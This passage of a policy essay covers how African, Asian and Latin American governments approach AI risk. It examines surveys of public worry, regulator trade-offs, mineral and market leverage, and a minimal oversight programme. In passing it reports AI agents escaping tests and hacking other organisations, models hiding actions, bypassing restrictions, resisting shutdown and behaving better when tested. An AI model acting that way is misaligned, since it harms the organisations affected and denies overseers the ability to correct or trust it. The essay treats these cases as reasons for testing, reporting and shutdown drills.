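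A distant risk can also arrive sooner than officials expect. When African ministers adopted their strategy in July 2024, an AI agent escaping from a test and hacking another organisation was still a hypothetical scenario. Two years later, American laboratories were reporting real cases. The African Union doesn't plan to review its strategy until 2027. South Africa's withdrawn draft allowed for a review every three years, or sooner after a significant change in technology, and the provision for an earlier review now looks like one of its better ideas. But not every distant risk arrives, and preparing for all of them would crowd out a government's other work.

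### What experiments have found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

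The researchers assigned one group of participants to read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

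People who read the warnings thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their belief that AI could cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a less certain 0.12 in the third. In the third experiment, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

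One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjusting for the large number of hypotheses being tested, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third, larger experiment found no such effect, so chance is a reasonable explanation. But it had no British participants, so an effect in Britain is still possible.

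Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence against the idea that fear of one danger simply displaces fear of another. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Some evidence suggests that campaigners who fear extinction would still do well to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

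We can infer little from this about a ministry in Lusaka or La Paz. Americans and Britons had heard a great deal about AI and extinction by 2024, so five more headlines may have changed little. People who were new to the idea might react more strongly, in either direction. The immediate harms also differ in places where people encounter AI through a data-labelling job or a refused loan. Repeating the experiment in Kenya or Brazil would be cheap and would answer at least this part of the question.

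It still wouldn't answer the African critics, who object to how time and money are spent. People can worry about present harms and advanced AI at once, but officials and donors have limited time and money to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. A better test would track the budgets and staff of AI regulators and donors over several years to see whether spending on present harms fell wherever spending on advanced AI rose.

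Official strategies offer a rough check on whether warnings about AGI distract from current harms. The African Union's strategy sets out 15 areas for action, and only about four are mainly about risk: regulation, reliable information, ethical principles and technical safety. Most of the rest promote AI through investment, skills, start-ups and wider use. The strategy's single clause about existential risk can hardly have crowded out work on discrimination or surveillance, and if anything has done so, the desire for more AI is the likelier cause.

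### A regulator with ten staff

Suppose that a small country's AI regulator has ten staff and has to decide what they will do for the next five years. They could fight fraud that uses AI, such as cloned voices asking relatives for money. Or they could work on the risk of a severe AI failure, in which an agent from abroad gets out of control and disables banks and electricity. A simple way to compare the options is to multiply three numbers:

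expected saving = chance of the harm × loss if it happens × share of the loss that the staff would prevent

All the numbers below are invented. The severe failure appears twice because the staff could either try to persuade foreign developers to be more careful or prepare their own country with backup payment systems and practice at restoring power.

| | Fight fraud | Persuade foreign developers | Prepare for a severe failure |
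|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within five years | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Loss if it happens | $500 million | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss | $500 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Share the ten staff prevent | 4% | 0.01% | 3% |
| Expected saving | $20 million | $0.1 million | $30 million |

The severe failure has twice the expected loss of fraud, but the staff's best choice also depends on how much they can achieve. If they can only write to California, they should fight fraud. If they can prepare the country, they should do that instead. The chance and size of the disaster are the same in both cases, so the ranking changes only because of how much the staff can achieve, for which the break-even point is 2%.

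Much of the public argument is about the first number, the chance of disaster, but that chance matters here only when there is something useful to do. Even if the severe failure were certain, persuading foreign developers would save just $2 million. For preparation, the chance can change the ranking, because work on fraud ranks higher again when the chance is below about 3.3%. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than that, so a regulator couldn't be very sure of the ranking.

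The regulator can also split its ten staff between the two tasks. The first few people on a problem usually achieve the most, because they do the obvious things. Say that two staff could achieve half the benefit of preparation, worth $15 million, while the other eight prevented 3.5% of the fraud, worth $17.5 million. The total would be $32.5 million, more than the regulator would gain by putting all ten on either task.

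Losing $50 hurts a street trader more than it hurts a bank, which is a reason to give fraud more weight than its dollar cost alone would justify. Extinction, by contrast, can be given too much weight, because anyone who values humanity's survival highly enough can make almost any effort to protect it look worthwhile, however unlikely the effort is to succeed. A regulator that accepted this reasoning would never get to fraud. Limiting the comparison to disasters that a country could survive is a bit arbitrary, but it keeps the question to one that ten people can do something about.

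### Policies that serve both, and policies that don't

Protection against current harms and protection against AGI overlap most clearly in cyber defence. A bank with good backups and strict limits on who can enter its systems is safer from both criminals and an AI agent that has escaped from a test. The African Union already wants its members to upgrade their cybersecurity to deal with AI, so a minister could support this without having any opinion on AGI.

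Incident reporting can help with both present harms and the risks of AGI if officials design it well. The African Union proposes public registers that list the AI systems in use, the people they may affect, any incidents, and how to make a complaint. Such a register would help someone who has wrongly lost a welfare payment. But if a model hides what it is doing, nobody may know they have grounds to complain. To catch such cases, the organisations that run AI systems would also have to file reports, and state whether a system had ignored an instruction or got round a restriction.

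Tests for present harms and tests for AGI risks could use the same laboratory, computers and legal right to examine a model, but they require different skills. Checking whether a lender refuses more women than men takes statistics and a good set of loan records. Finding out whether a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested is a research problem that leading laboratories haven't solved. A small team would sensibly start with tests like the lending one and add the other kind when it could use methods developed abroad.

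South Africa is now deciding whether to have a testing body. Morwane told TechCentral in July that the department was reconsidering the seven new institutions in the first draft, including the safety institute. Khusela Diko, who chairs the parliamentary committee on communications, would rather strengthen existing regulators, such as those for telecommunications, personal data, competition and consumer protection. That would save scarce staff, but each of those regulators already has a present harm to deal with, and none is an obvious choice to handle a model that evades its operators. Unless the new policy gives one of them that job, work on near-term harms may crowd out work on this more distant one.

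The African Union supports building datasets in African languages mainly for inclusion and culture, which seem like near-term concerns. The same data could also make models safer by strengthening their safeguards in those languages. But a model that is better at Hausa can also write more convincing scams in Hausa.

Other policies do compete for time and money. Licensing enormous training runs would use up a regulator's time in a country where nobody carries them out. Regularly attending summits on frontier AI is expensive for a small ministry, and so is running a national alignment research programme. Meanwhile, inspecting mines, protecting data workers and retraining people who lose their jobs would do almost nothing to keep an advanced model under control. These may well be better uses of the money, but a government that chooses them should not assume that it has also dealt with the problem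 of controlling advanced models.

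## Are people outside the West less worried about AI?

Governments that promote AI and say little about AGI often have public opinion behind them. In most surveys, people in Asia, Africa and Latin America are more hopeful about AI than people in Western countries, and fewer of them expect it to destroy jobs. But pollsters have mostly asked about work and everyday life. They have seldom asked people outside the West whether AI might escape human control or kill everyone, and most of the evidence on those questions comes from China.

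Most of the figures come from four large studies. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) is the fifth in a yearly series. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents early results from a Gallup project that will cover about 140 countries. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares rich countries with middle-income ones. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of trust by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG.

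| | Where | Who and when | What people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 32 countries | Mostly members of online panels, 2026 | Whether AI excites them and whether it makes them nervous |
| Diego-Rosell (Gallup) | 37 countries, including China | At least 1,000 people in each, published September 2026 | Yes or no to a list of feelings, such as happy, sad or worried |
| Pew Research Center | 36 countries, not including China | 41,113 adults in 35 countries plus two American samples, February to June 2026 | Whether they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both |
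| Gillespie and colleagues | 47 countries | More than 48,000 people, November 2024 to January 2025 | Whether they are willing to trust AI |

### Excited and nervous at once

Cave reports in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that, on average, 72% of the people Gallup interviewed felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry, so at least 13% felt both. More than 90% of people in China and Vietnam expected AI mostly to improve daily life, as did over two-thirds in Nigeria, Israel and Singapore. Only 36% of Americans thought AI was mostly helpful.

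Few people say they are mainly excited about AI when Pew asks them to weigh excitement against concern. In the typical middle-income country, 13% were more excited than concerned, about the same as the 14% in the typical rich country. The gap in concern was larger, with 31% mainly concerned in the typical middle-income country and 40% in the typical rich one. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported Pew's results for the year before, when 16% of Indians were mainly excited, 19% were mainly concerned, 39% felt both equally and the remaining quarter gave no answer. In Brazil, 48% were mainly concerned, compared with 50% in the United States.

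When Gallup tested its questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, it found that a forced choice works badly because people can be both hopeful and worried about AI. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes an Indian woman who was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African businessman proudly called ChatGPT his 15th employee, but also feared for jobs in his country and thought AI was "gonna kill us" because it knows people's weaknesses. Ipsos also found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often felt both.

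South Korea is the clearest example of a country where both concern and excitement about AI are high. Around seven in ten or more adults there expect AI to cause job losses over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). Yet 61% are equally concerned and excited, and 21% are mainly excited.

### Trust in what?

Gillespie and colleagues asked people about their trust in AI itself, which is different from trust in whoever regulates it. Worldwide, 46% were willing to trust AI, as The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports. But 83% expected it to bring a wide range of benefits, which means many people expect benefits from AI without being willing to trust it. People in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich ones.

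In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. In 2026, about eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted theirs to do so, according to Pew's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026).

Only 4% of the Bangladeshis had heard or read a lot about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026), so they were probably judging their government in general rather than its AI policy. Trust in a foreign country to regulate AI also seems to depend on people's general opinion of that country. Among Peruvians who like China, 57% trust it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those who dislike it.

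### Worry about jobs

In the typical rich country, 55% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 36% in the typical middle-income country. More people are unsure in the middle-income countries (34%, compared with 22%), but that explains little of the gap, since the figures are still roughly 71% and 55% when unsure respondents are excluded.

Few people outside the West expect AI to bring a jobs boom, though. In 34 of the 37 places Pew surveyed, people were more likely to think AI would reduce the number of jobs than increase it. Worry was relatively low in Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines. The Philippine result is striking because the country's call centres are so exposed to AI.

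In a University College London survey reported by the South China Morning Post, fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find a job. They may still not feel safe. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* points out that many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and argues that for them optimism and fear "can look identical from the outside". Someone who spends every evening learning to use AI might love it or be terrified of being left behind.

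*Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) used survey answers from more than 48,000 people in 16 Latin American countries, collected in four rounds between 2017 and 2023. Fear of losing jobs to AI was widespread throughout and highest in 2018. But the pollsters had changed how they framed the question, which probably explains part of the peak.

### Worry about human survival

Plenty of figures on public worry about AI exist for Western countries. Nearly three in four Americans fear that AI could threaten human survival, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). A September 2026 poll for Politico, reported in Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, covered the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. In each country, more than half saw at least a "moderate" risk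 that AI would "destroy humanity".

The most useful comparison from outside the West is an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious (Corvino and Li 2024, in *Survey*). Only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. In a 2023 American poll with similar wording, 44% thought such a threat very or somewhat likely. Half of the students still expected AI to become more intelligent than people one day. But only 35% supported a six-month pause in developing large AI systems, compared with about 60% of Americans.

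The students' other answers complicate this. When Corvino and Li asked them to rank possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last when a research group asked them a nearly identical question. But when the students chose the AI risk that concerned them most, existential risk was the second most common choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy. These answers can be consistent, since a person may think a disaster unlikely and still worry about it most because of what is at stake.

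National polls that ask about AGI, superintelligence or extinction in India, Africa or Latin America are very hard to find. The closest is a survey by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson report that loss of human control was among the most common fears, alongside job losses and misuse, and that many people described AI "taking control". Nigerians were the most hopeful about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. But Zhang and Johnson don't break down the fear of losing control by country, so it could have come mostly from Americans and Canadians, who were the most pessimistic overall.

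Evidence on expert opinion is just as patchy. The survey of 2,778 AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% for catastrophe, but that single figure can't show whether Chinese or Indian researchers disagree with American ones. In China, Yi Zeng's Center for Long-Term AI asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI". Corvino and Li report that 76% thought it achievable, though most did not expect it before 2050. The term covers both AGI and superintelligence, so people who gave the same answer could have had very different systems in mind. The results also date from 2023, before AI agents became common. Surveys that compare officials' views by region are even harder to find.

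### Who answers, and how freely?

Online panels miss people who are offline, so in poorer countries they over-represent educated people in cities. This probably makes those countries look keener on AI than they are. Poushter and colleagues found that people who use the internet almost constantly are more likely to be mainly excited about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on several of these surveys, calls Southeast Asian countries consistently the most optimistic. But when Pew interviewed Indonesians face to face in 2025, only 14% were mainly excited. The difference comes partly from how the questions were worded and probably partly from who answered.

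Face-to-face interviews have a different problem, because many people know too little about AI to have a view. In the typical middle-income country, 28% of adults had heard nothing about it. Gallup designed its survey to skip the attitude questions for such people, so its results for poorer countries may describe only better-informed people.

Translation can also change a question. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally into Chinese, so they wrote "frontier AI", which a student could take to mean the best chatbot on the market. Lau and Nugroho found that an abstract definition of AI confused people in all four countries, and that most people thought of chatbots when they heard the term. Researchers would have to explain superintelligence at length to such people, and the explanation could easily sway their answers either way.

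Fear of speaking freely may also have affected the Chinese students' answers, since they answered anonymously but had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid. The government would like to hear that it should regulate AI, and 85% of the students said so. But large majorities of Americans also wanted regulation in two of the three polls that Corvino and Li cite, so fear isn't needed to explain that result. Its effect on the question about extinction is harder to judge. In April 2024 a cautious student might have chosen optimism, but the safe answer is less obvious now that Xi has spoken publicly about losing control of AI, so it would be interesting to repeat the survey.

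### Is extinction a Western worry?

Frimpong (2024), in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, reviews 150 studies from 2018 to 2023, found by searching in English, but did not poll anyone. Frimpong lists existential risk among Western fears and says that Africans worry more about inequality and dependence on foreign technology. The paper's source for existential risk as a Western fear is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose arguments about superintelligence are not evidence of what Kenyans fear.

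Optimism about AI's effects on daily life is weak evidence that people aren't worried about catastrophe. A Nigerian nurse may expect AI to help her patients next year and also think it could kill everyone in thirty years. Husan Chahal, a researcher on AI risk at the National Bureau of Asian Research, made a similar point to Cave about governments in Asia. They mostly present AI as a tool for economic development, but this "doesn't necessarily mean they're unconcerned about catastrophic risks".

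The Chinese students give the claim some support, because they were well informed about AI and still much less worried about it than Americans. But they answered five months before Chinese officials published their first loss-of-control scenario, and two years before AI agents hacked other organisations during tests. They are also a tiny elite in one country, so their answers are not a sound basis for guessing what people in Lagos or Lima think.

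People outside the West may be less worried partly because they have heard less about AI. Hindustan Times' *Is AI a 'first world problem' right now?* notes that India came 34th out of 37 for the share of people who had heard or read a lot about AI. In the United States, the share who were mainly concerned rose from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2026, as people heard more about it. Within a country, however, people who have heard more about AI are often less concerned. Among Germans who had heard a lot about it, 26% were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. These surveys therefore don't show whether learning more about AI would make Indians more or less worried.

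### Does trust make people easier to fool?

Abungu and colleagues used an earlier trust survey by Gillespie's team to argue that people in the Global South are easier for AI to manipulate. The newer study includes figures closer to actual behaviour. It found that 66% of people rely on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. Only 46% are willing to trust AI, so some people probably rely on it without trusting it, although the figures may not cover exactly the same people, and those who use AI at work could be more trusting than average. If people do rely on AI they don't trust, low trust doesn't protect them much. But these figures measure carelessness, not manipulation, and they depend on people admitting that they don't check.

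Trust in governments may create a different weakness. If eight in ten Pakistanis already believe their country can regulate AI effectively, its ministers face little public pressure to hire people who can test AI models.

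## What can governments without frontier AI companies do?

Even if a government hired people to test AI models, its laws would address only part of the problem. If Kenya banned a model that runs on servers in Virginia, Kenyans could still use it through a virtual private network, which hides where a user is. Abungu and colleagues point out that even China's elaborate internet firewall doesn't stop everyone. Officials could instead try to slow the data centres that process users' requests, but they would have to know which ones to target, and many are abroad.

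A government has more control over the AI that institutions use than over what people use on their phones. A bank or public hospital signs contracts, pays invoices and answers to a regulator, so it can't hide its use of a banned model for long. But domestic rules on AI use don't change which models foreign developers train next. To affect that, a government needs some influence abroad.

### Can a bystander change the outcome?

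Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argued that people who work on catastrophic risks from AI had concentrated on the United States, China and Europe and overlooked everyone else. They define "highly capable AI" more strictly than the 2024 paper does, as AI that outperforms the best people at advanced tasks, makes and carries out plans, and is aware of its strategic position. Their central claim is that a misaligned system of this kind could result from work done in a Global South country, where someone might train, help to train or modify it. That country's laws would then matter even if it had no frontier company. Many of their examples come from India and Singapore, though, so the argument is weaker for Malawi or Bolivia.

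Training a large model takes a big data centre, but it doesn't have to be near the model's users. Abungu, Malonza and Adan reasoned that cheap land, tax breaks and laws that keep citizens' data at home could draw training runs to countries such as India. At the time, a data centre needed about 10 megawatts to host a suitable cluster of computers, and by one estimate only 325 to 1,400 in the world were big enough. A host country could send inspectors at random and make companies report large training runs, check the identity of anyone renting the computers, and pause if a model showed both significant abilities and signs of misalignment.

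Where a developer trains a model, this gives the host country strong influence, because it can act before the model is finished. But few countries are likely to host such training. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi is to have 500 times those 10 megawatts, so the candidates are now countries with a great deal of electricity and money. India may still be one, since Amazon and Microsoft each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there. A company that dislikes the host's conditions can also train its next model elsewhere. Inspectors who visit a data centre will learn little about what a model is doing unless they can read its logs.

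More countries have a role through their workers, since people in countries such as Kenya, Uganda and India do much of the data labelling and rating of AI answers. The outsourcing firm Sama reportedly paid Kenyan labellers about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu, Malonza and Adan propose that governments raise the minimum wage for this work, require psychological support and tax the firms more heavily. These measures would protect workers and make highly capable AI more expensive to build.

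Raising the pay of people who rate AI outputs is a good way to protect workers, but it is probably the weakest of Abungu, Malonza and Adan's ideas for slowing down AI. Suppose that a developer pays 1,000 raters $15 a day for 250 days a year, or $3.75 million in total. Doubling their pay would cost about a thousandth of the $4 billion that Amazon said in 2023 it might invest in Anthropic. Abungu, Malonza and Adan concede that the leading companies may just pay the extra money. The companies could also move the work to another country or have AI do more of the rating. Worse, the extra cost would fall on alignment, because human ratings are one of the main ways to make a model behave well. A company that wanted to save money might therefore align its models less carefully.

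People in any country can modify an open-weight model. In 2023 a team retrained one of Meta's models on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT, and GPT-4 rated the result at 92% of ChatGPT's quality. In more careful tests, such models mostly copied the style of ChatGPT's answers without the knowledge behind them, although a larger and better set of training examples could narrow the gap. Abungu, Malonza and Adan want anyone who modifies the most advanced open models to assess the risks and report problems to a government agency. If the risks looked severe or very uncertain, the developer would need approval before releasing a model as capable as the leading ones. They note that Kenya's cybersecurity law already contains a similar duty to report.

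This proposal has become more relevant since 2023 because open-weight models have improved so much, and a government can apply it entirely within its own borders. It would catch a careless start-up in Nairobi or Bengaluru, but not a criminal or someone who downloads the same model abroad.

Their remaining option is diplomacy. During the HIV epidemic, South Africa led developing countries in arguing that public health mattered more than drug patents, and in 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could license cheap copies of patented medicines. This precedent is encouraging, but those countries had an easier task because they wanted permission to do something themselves, and some already had factories that could make the drugs. Governments without frontier AI companies would be asking American and Chinese companies to limit their own AI development.

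Abungu, Malonza and Adan also warn that governments that come to believe highly capable AI is essential for development may instead use this influence to support weaker international rules, and may relax their own data and labour laws to attract developers. Official strategies in Africa and India present AI mainly as a route to development, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

### Bargaining as customers

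*The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by Sundeep Waslekar's Mumbai think tank, Strategic Foresight Group, proposes that countries that import AI use access to their markets as leverage. It calls rules for developers "supply-side" governance, which depends on the few countries where the developers are. Under "demand-side" governance, importing countries would set conditions for any AI system used in their markets, such as risk assessments, certificates, insurance and safeguards for infrastructure. Brazil and South Africa could bargain with their large markets, and the United Arab Emirates with its investment in AI infrastructure. A panel at the report's launch in Geneva in July 2026 also discussed using minerals to bargain, according to ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the event.

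The countries would also join a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes its five parts:

- an accord against AI that enables weapons of mass destruction or could irreversibly escape human control;
- common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks;
- an exchange for reports of incidents and near misses;
- an international insurance facility;
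- a "two-key" system, in which the most dangerous scientific models need approval from both the developer and an independent body before release.

Countries that act together as customers can get tests, information and better safeguards from an AI developer, but they are unlikely to get a halt. For example, imagined figures might have ten countries each bringing a developer $30 million a year, and a safety test costing $50 million. A country that demands its own test will lose its supplier. If all ten accept the same test, the developer would lose $300 million in annual sales by refusing, so it will probably comply. But if they ask it to delay its next model by six months, and the delay would cost $5 billion, it will abandon all ten markets.

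Sales rules also come too late to prevent accidents during tests, such as those in the United States in July 2026. Buyers could partly solve this by making a company's conduct inside its laboratory a condition of sale. For example, they could buy only from developers that report escapes from test environments and let an outside institute examine how they contain their models.

Some details of the compact look less promising. Waslekar suggested that countries treat models as high-risk if their training used more than 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. South Korea's law combines the lower figure with other conditions and may apply to nobody, so a coalition could bargain hard for a rule that covers very little. Insurance would help with limited disasters, because insurers would demand safety standards before covering a risky system. But no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, and a company that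 doesn't expect to survive one has little reason to worry about paying for the damage.

The ICT4Peace press release *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) lists the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa among the countries whose approaches to extreme risks increasingly complement each other. This seems overstated, since the American delegation rejected global governance in Delhi and South Africa still has no AI policy. Strategic Foresight Group itself acknowledges that some countries avoid discussing extreme risks.

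### Would minerals give poor countries more power?

Data centres need metals, so minerals look like a stronger bargaining tool than customers. Ruthenium is a good test because it comes largely from South Africa and is in demand for AI. Manufacturers use it in the magnetic layers of hard disks, which data centres need to store large amounts of data. Its price rose from $560 an ounce to about $1,750 in the year to March 2026, according to Reuters' *AI demand drives ruthenium prices to new highs*.

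South Africa has a real hold on the ruthenium supply because the metal comes only as a by-product of mining platinum and related metals. Other countries can't just open a ruthenium mine when the price rises. World output is only tens of tonnes a year, according to *身價飆漲3倍！AI帶旺冷門金屬「釕」 2台廠悄悄卡位* (2026), in the Taiwanese magazine 遠見. Supply fell short by almost a quarter of annual consumption in 2025, according to Seyfferth's *Ruthenium* (2026), and analysts expected a shortfall of 203,000 ounces, or about six tonnes, in 2026.

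It is much less clear how much of the metal AI uses. Hard disks also hold films, bank records and office files, and chemical companies use ruthenium as a catalyst. Neither Reuters nor 遠見 gives a figure for AI's share of demand, and some of the price rise probably comes from investors who buy ruthenium as a bet on AI. If, for illustration, data centres took half of the supply and AI accounted for a third of their use, five-sixths of the metal that South Africa withheld would otherwise have gone to other users. The damage to those users could be even greater, because AI companies can afford to outbid most of them for whatever is left.

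Hard-disk manufacturers have no cheaper substitute for ruthenium yet, but data centres could store more on solid-state drives, which cost more, and recyclers already recover some ruthenium. Harmon and Blakemore's *Innovation as resilience* recommends that importing countries prepare for shortages by substituting materials, using less of them and redesigning products. An embargo would also leave existing data centres running. It would most likely make storage more expensive, which would inconvenience AI companies without making any model safer. Chipmakers also use ruthenium in the masks that print advanced chips. AI developers depend more directly on these chips than on disks, but the quantities of ruthenium are presumably small enough to stockpile.

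South Africa could restrict ruthenium without many partners, but it would then risk retaliation for a benefit shared by the whole world. A coalition could share the risk if each member restricted a different mineral. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which supplies about 70% of the world's cobalt according to Premium Times' *Africa and AI Reckoning* (2026), has shown that a poor country can limit exports. Népszava's *Az AI nyersanyagéhsége újrarajzolja a réz, a kobalt és a ritkaföldfémek világpiacát* reports that the country banned cobalt exports and then switched to quotas. But it did so to bring more of the processing home, not to make AI safer, and in September 2026 it set up a task force to carry out a minerals agreement with the United States.

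Other possible members have also made their own deals. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, and signed a separate minerals agreement with Brazil, according to The Telegraph India's *Crucial deals*. About half of the 54 countries at an American-led minerals meeting that month were producers from the Global South, according to Dialogue Earth's *What does the US pursuit of critical minerals mean*. ECAEF's *Mineral diplomacy* finds little coherence even among the BRICS countries, which outsiders often take for an anti-Western minerals alliance. These governments want investment and jobs from their minerals, and each would have to give up some of that in exchange for promises about AI.

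China has done better with gallium and germanium. Three years after it began restricting exports of these metals, Western countries still had no independent supply, according to Népszava. China's advantage comes largely from processing minerals after they are mined. It does more than 80% of the world's refining of critical minerals and holds nearly three-quarters of the mining patents filed from 1990 to 2023, a figure that [Re]Group's *School of Rock* cites. African countries would need years to build similar industries. Only one in three African projects to process minerals locally has secured the money it needs, according to research cited in DT Next's *Can AI mineral rush fuel just green shift?*.

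### Sovereign AI, hosted data centres and borrowed tests

A country can also try to reduce its dependence by building sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing power that it controls itself. Continental Currents' *What Does Sovereignty Mean, Anyway?* explains that governments use the term differently. The White House wants countries to build "sovereign" AI with American technology. The Indian government wants to decide who gets computing power in India and how companies handle data and develop models, regardless of who made the chips. In Delhi, Michael Kratsios rejected global governance and urged countries to pursue "a sovereign AI capability" instead, according to 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*.

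India's version offers real protection against dependence. When Anthropic suspended foreigners' access to its newest models in June 2026, a ministry running an open-weight model on its own computers could have kept working. A country that relied on American technology at every level might still need American chips, updates and permission.

Neither version does much about loss of control, because building a controllable model in India doesn't make one built in California any easier to control. Sovereign AI does give a country engineers who understand how models fail, which would help it evaluate foreign ones. It also creates another place where somebody could train a dangerous model. Abungu, Malonza and Adan thought that nationalism, combined with access to the best chips, made it fairly likely that some countries in the Global South would have the computing power to do so. A government that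 pays for a sovereign model should therefore accept the same reporting and pauses it would want from a foreign developer.

A government that hosts a foreign company's data centre can cut its power, which a customer can't do. That would help if a model were misbehaving there, but not if copies were running elsewhere. Requiring the company to report training runs would be more useful, since it might reveal a problem early. Governments should ask for such conditions before they sign. They may gain some bargaining power later, once the company has spent billions on buildings it can't move, but only if the contract lets them change the terms. As the Gulf deals show, hosting does little by itself to reduce dependence, but the host could ask for a share of the computing power for its own hospitals and universities.

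Using other countries' safety tests is by far the cheapest option. A small country could bar its banks and power companies from using a model until a trusted foreign institute had tested it, and would need only a few people who could understand the results. It might have a choice of testers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that South Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence by certifying AI systems and mediating between great powers that can't verify each other's claims.

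This would give some protection against loss of control by keeping models with known faults out of critical systems. But a model that behaves better during tests than in use would mislead both the tester and the importing country. The country would also depend on a foreign tester, who may never have tested the model in Hausa or Bengali. Dataquest's *87% of AI Models Come From Two Countries* argues that developing countries should set their own language and evaluation standards. A small local team could add language tests without repeating the foreign ones.

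### A minimum programme

Abungu and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with three main recommendations for governments. They should appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI specifically, write policies and eventually laws that deal with its risks, and form coalitions to press developers and Western governments. The paper doesn't estimate how many people this would take. For a country with a small civil service, five full-time staff might be enough to begin with, as in this illustration:

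| Part of the programme | Staff | Tasks in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Study group | Two officials, plus six outside experts who meet monthly | List the foreign models that banks, hospitals, power companies and telephone networks rely on; follow foreign test results and incidents; brief the cabinet twice; organise a shutdown drill |
| Policy clauses | A lawyer and a procurement specialist | Write conditions for using AI in critical services; put them into public contracts and regulators' rules |
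| Coalition | One diplomat | Agree with other importing countries on one set of tests and one incident form; present them to developers together |

The clauses could be short. For example, a power company might be allowed to use an AI agent on three conditions. The supplier would have to provide an independent test of whether the model resists being shut down, and report within three days any incident in which the model escaped from a test environment or bypassed a restriction. The power company would have to show that it could operate for two weeks without the agent.

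The last condition may be the most valuable, because it doesn't depend on a foreign company's honesty. A hospital that loses its AI service needs paper forms, backup systems and staff who have practised using them, whether Washington has cut off the model, the developer has shut it down in an emergency or hackers have disabled it. A yearly drill in which one ministry or bank turned off its foreign AI for a day would reveal most of the gaps cheaply. It would also get managers used to turning the system off, which they might otherwise hesitate to do when a model was misbehaving. These measures wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous model, but they would reduce the damage at home from either loss of control or dependence.

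India seems to have come closest to such a programme, apart from the richer Asian states that have working institutes. It has a group of ministers and officials, but the group deals with AI in general. It is also considering safeguards for frontier models, but the consultation paper on them has yet to be published. South Africa's withdrawn draft would have created a safety institute, which could have done some of the study group's work.

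Governments have shown more signs of interest in coalitions. ICT4Peace reports that representatives of African governments, which it doesn't name, spoke in support of the compact's recommendations at the Geneva launch. Kenya and South Africa endorsed the September call for control of frontier AI. Neither step commits a government to hire anyone or change a contract.

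## What have non-Western governments sought through international bodies?

Few governments outside the West joined Kenya and South Africa in endorsing the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI. In that month's debates at the United Nations, others asked for access to the technology and a role in writing its rules.

### The incident behind the call

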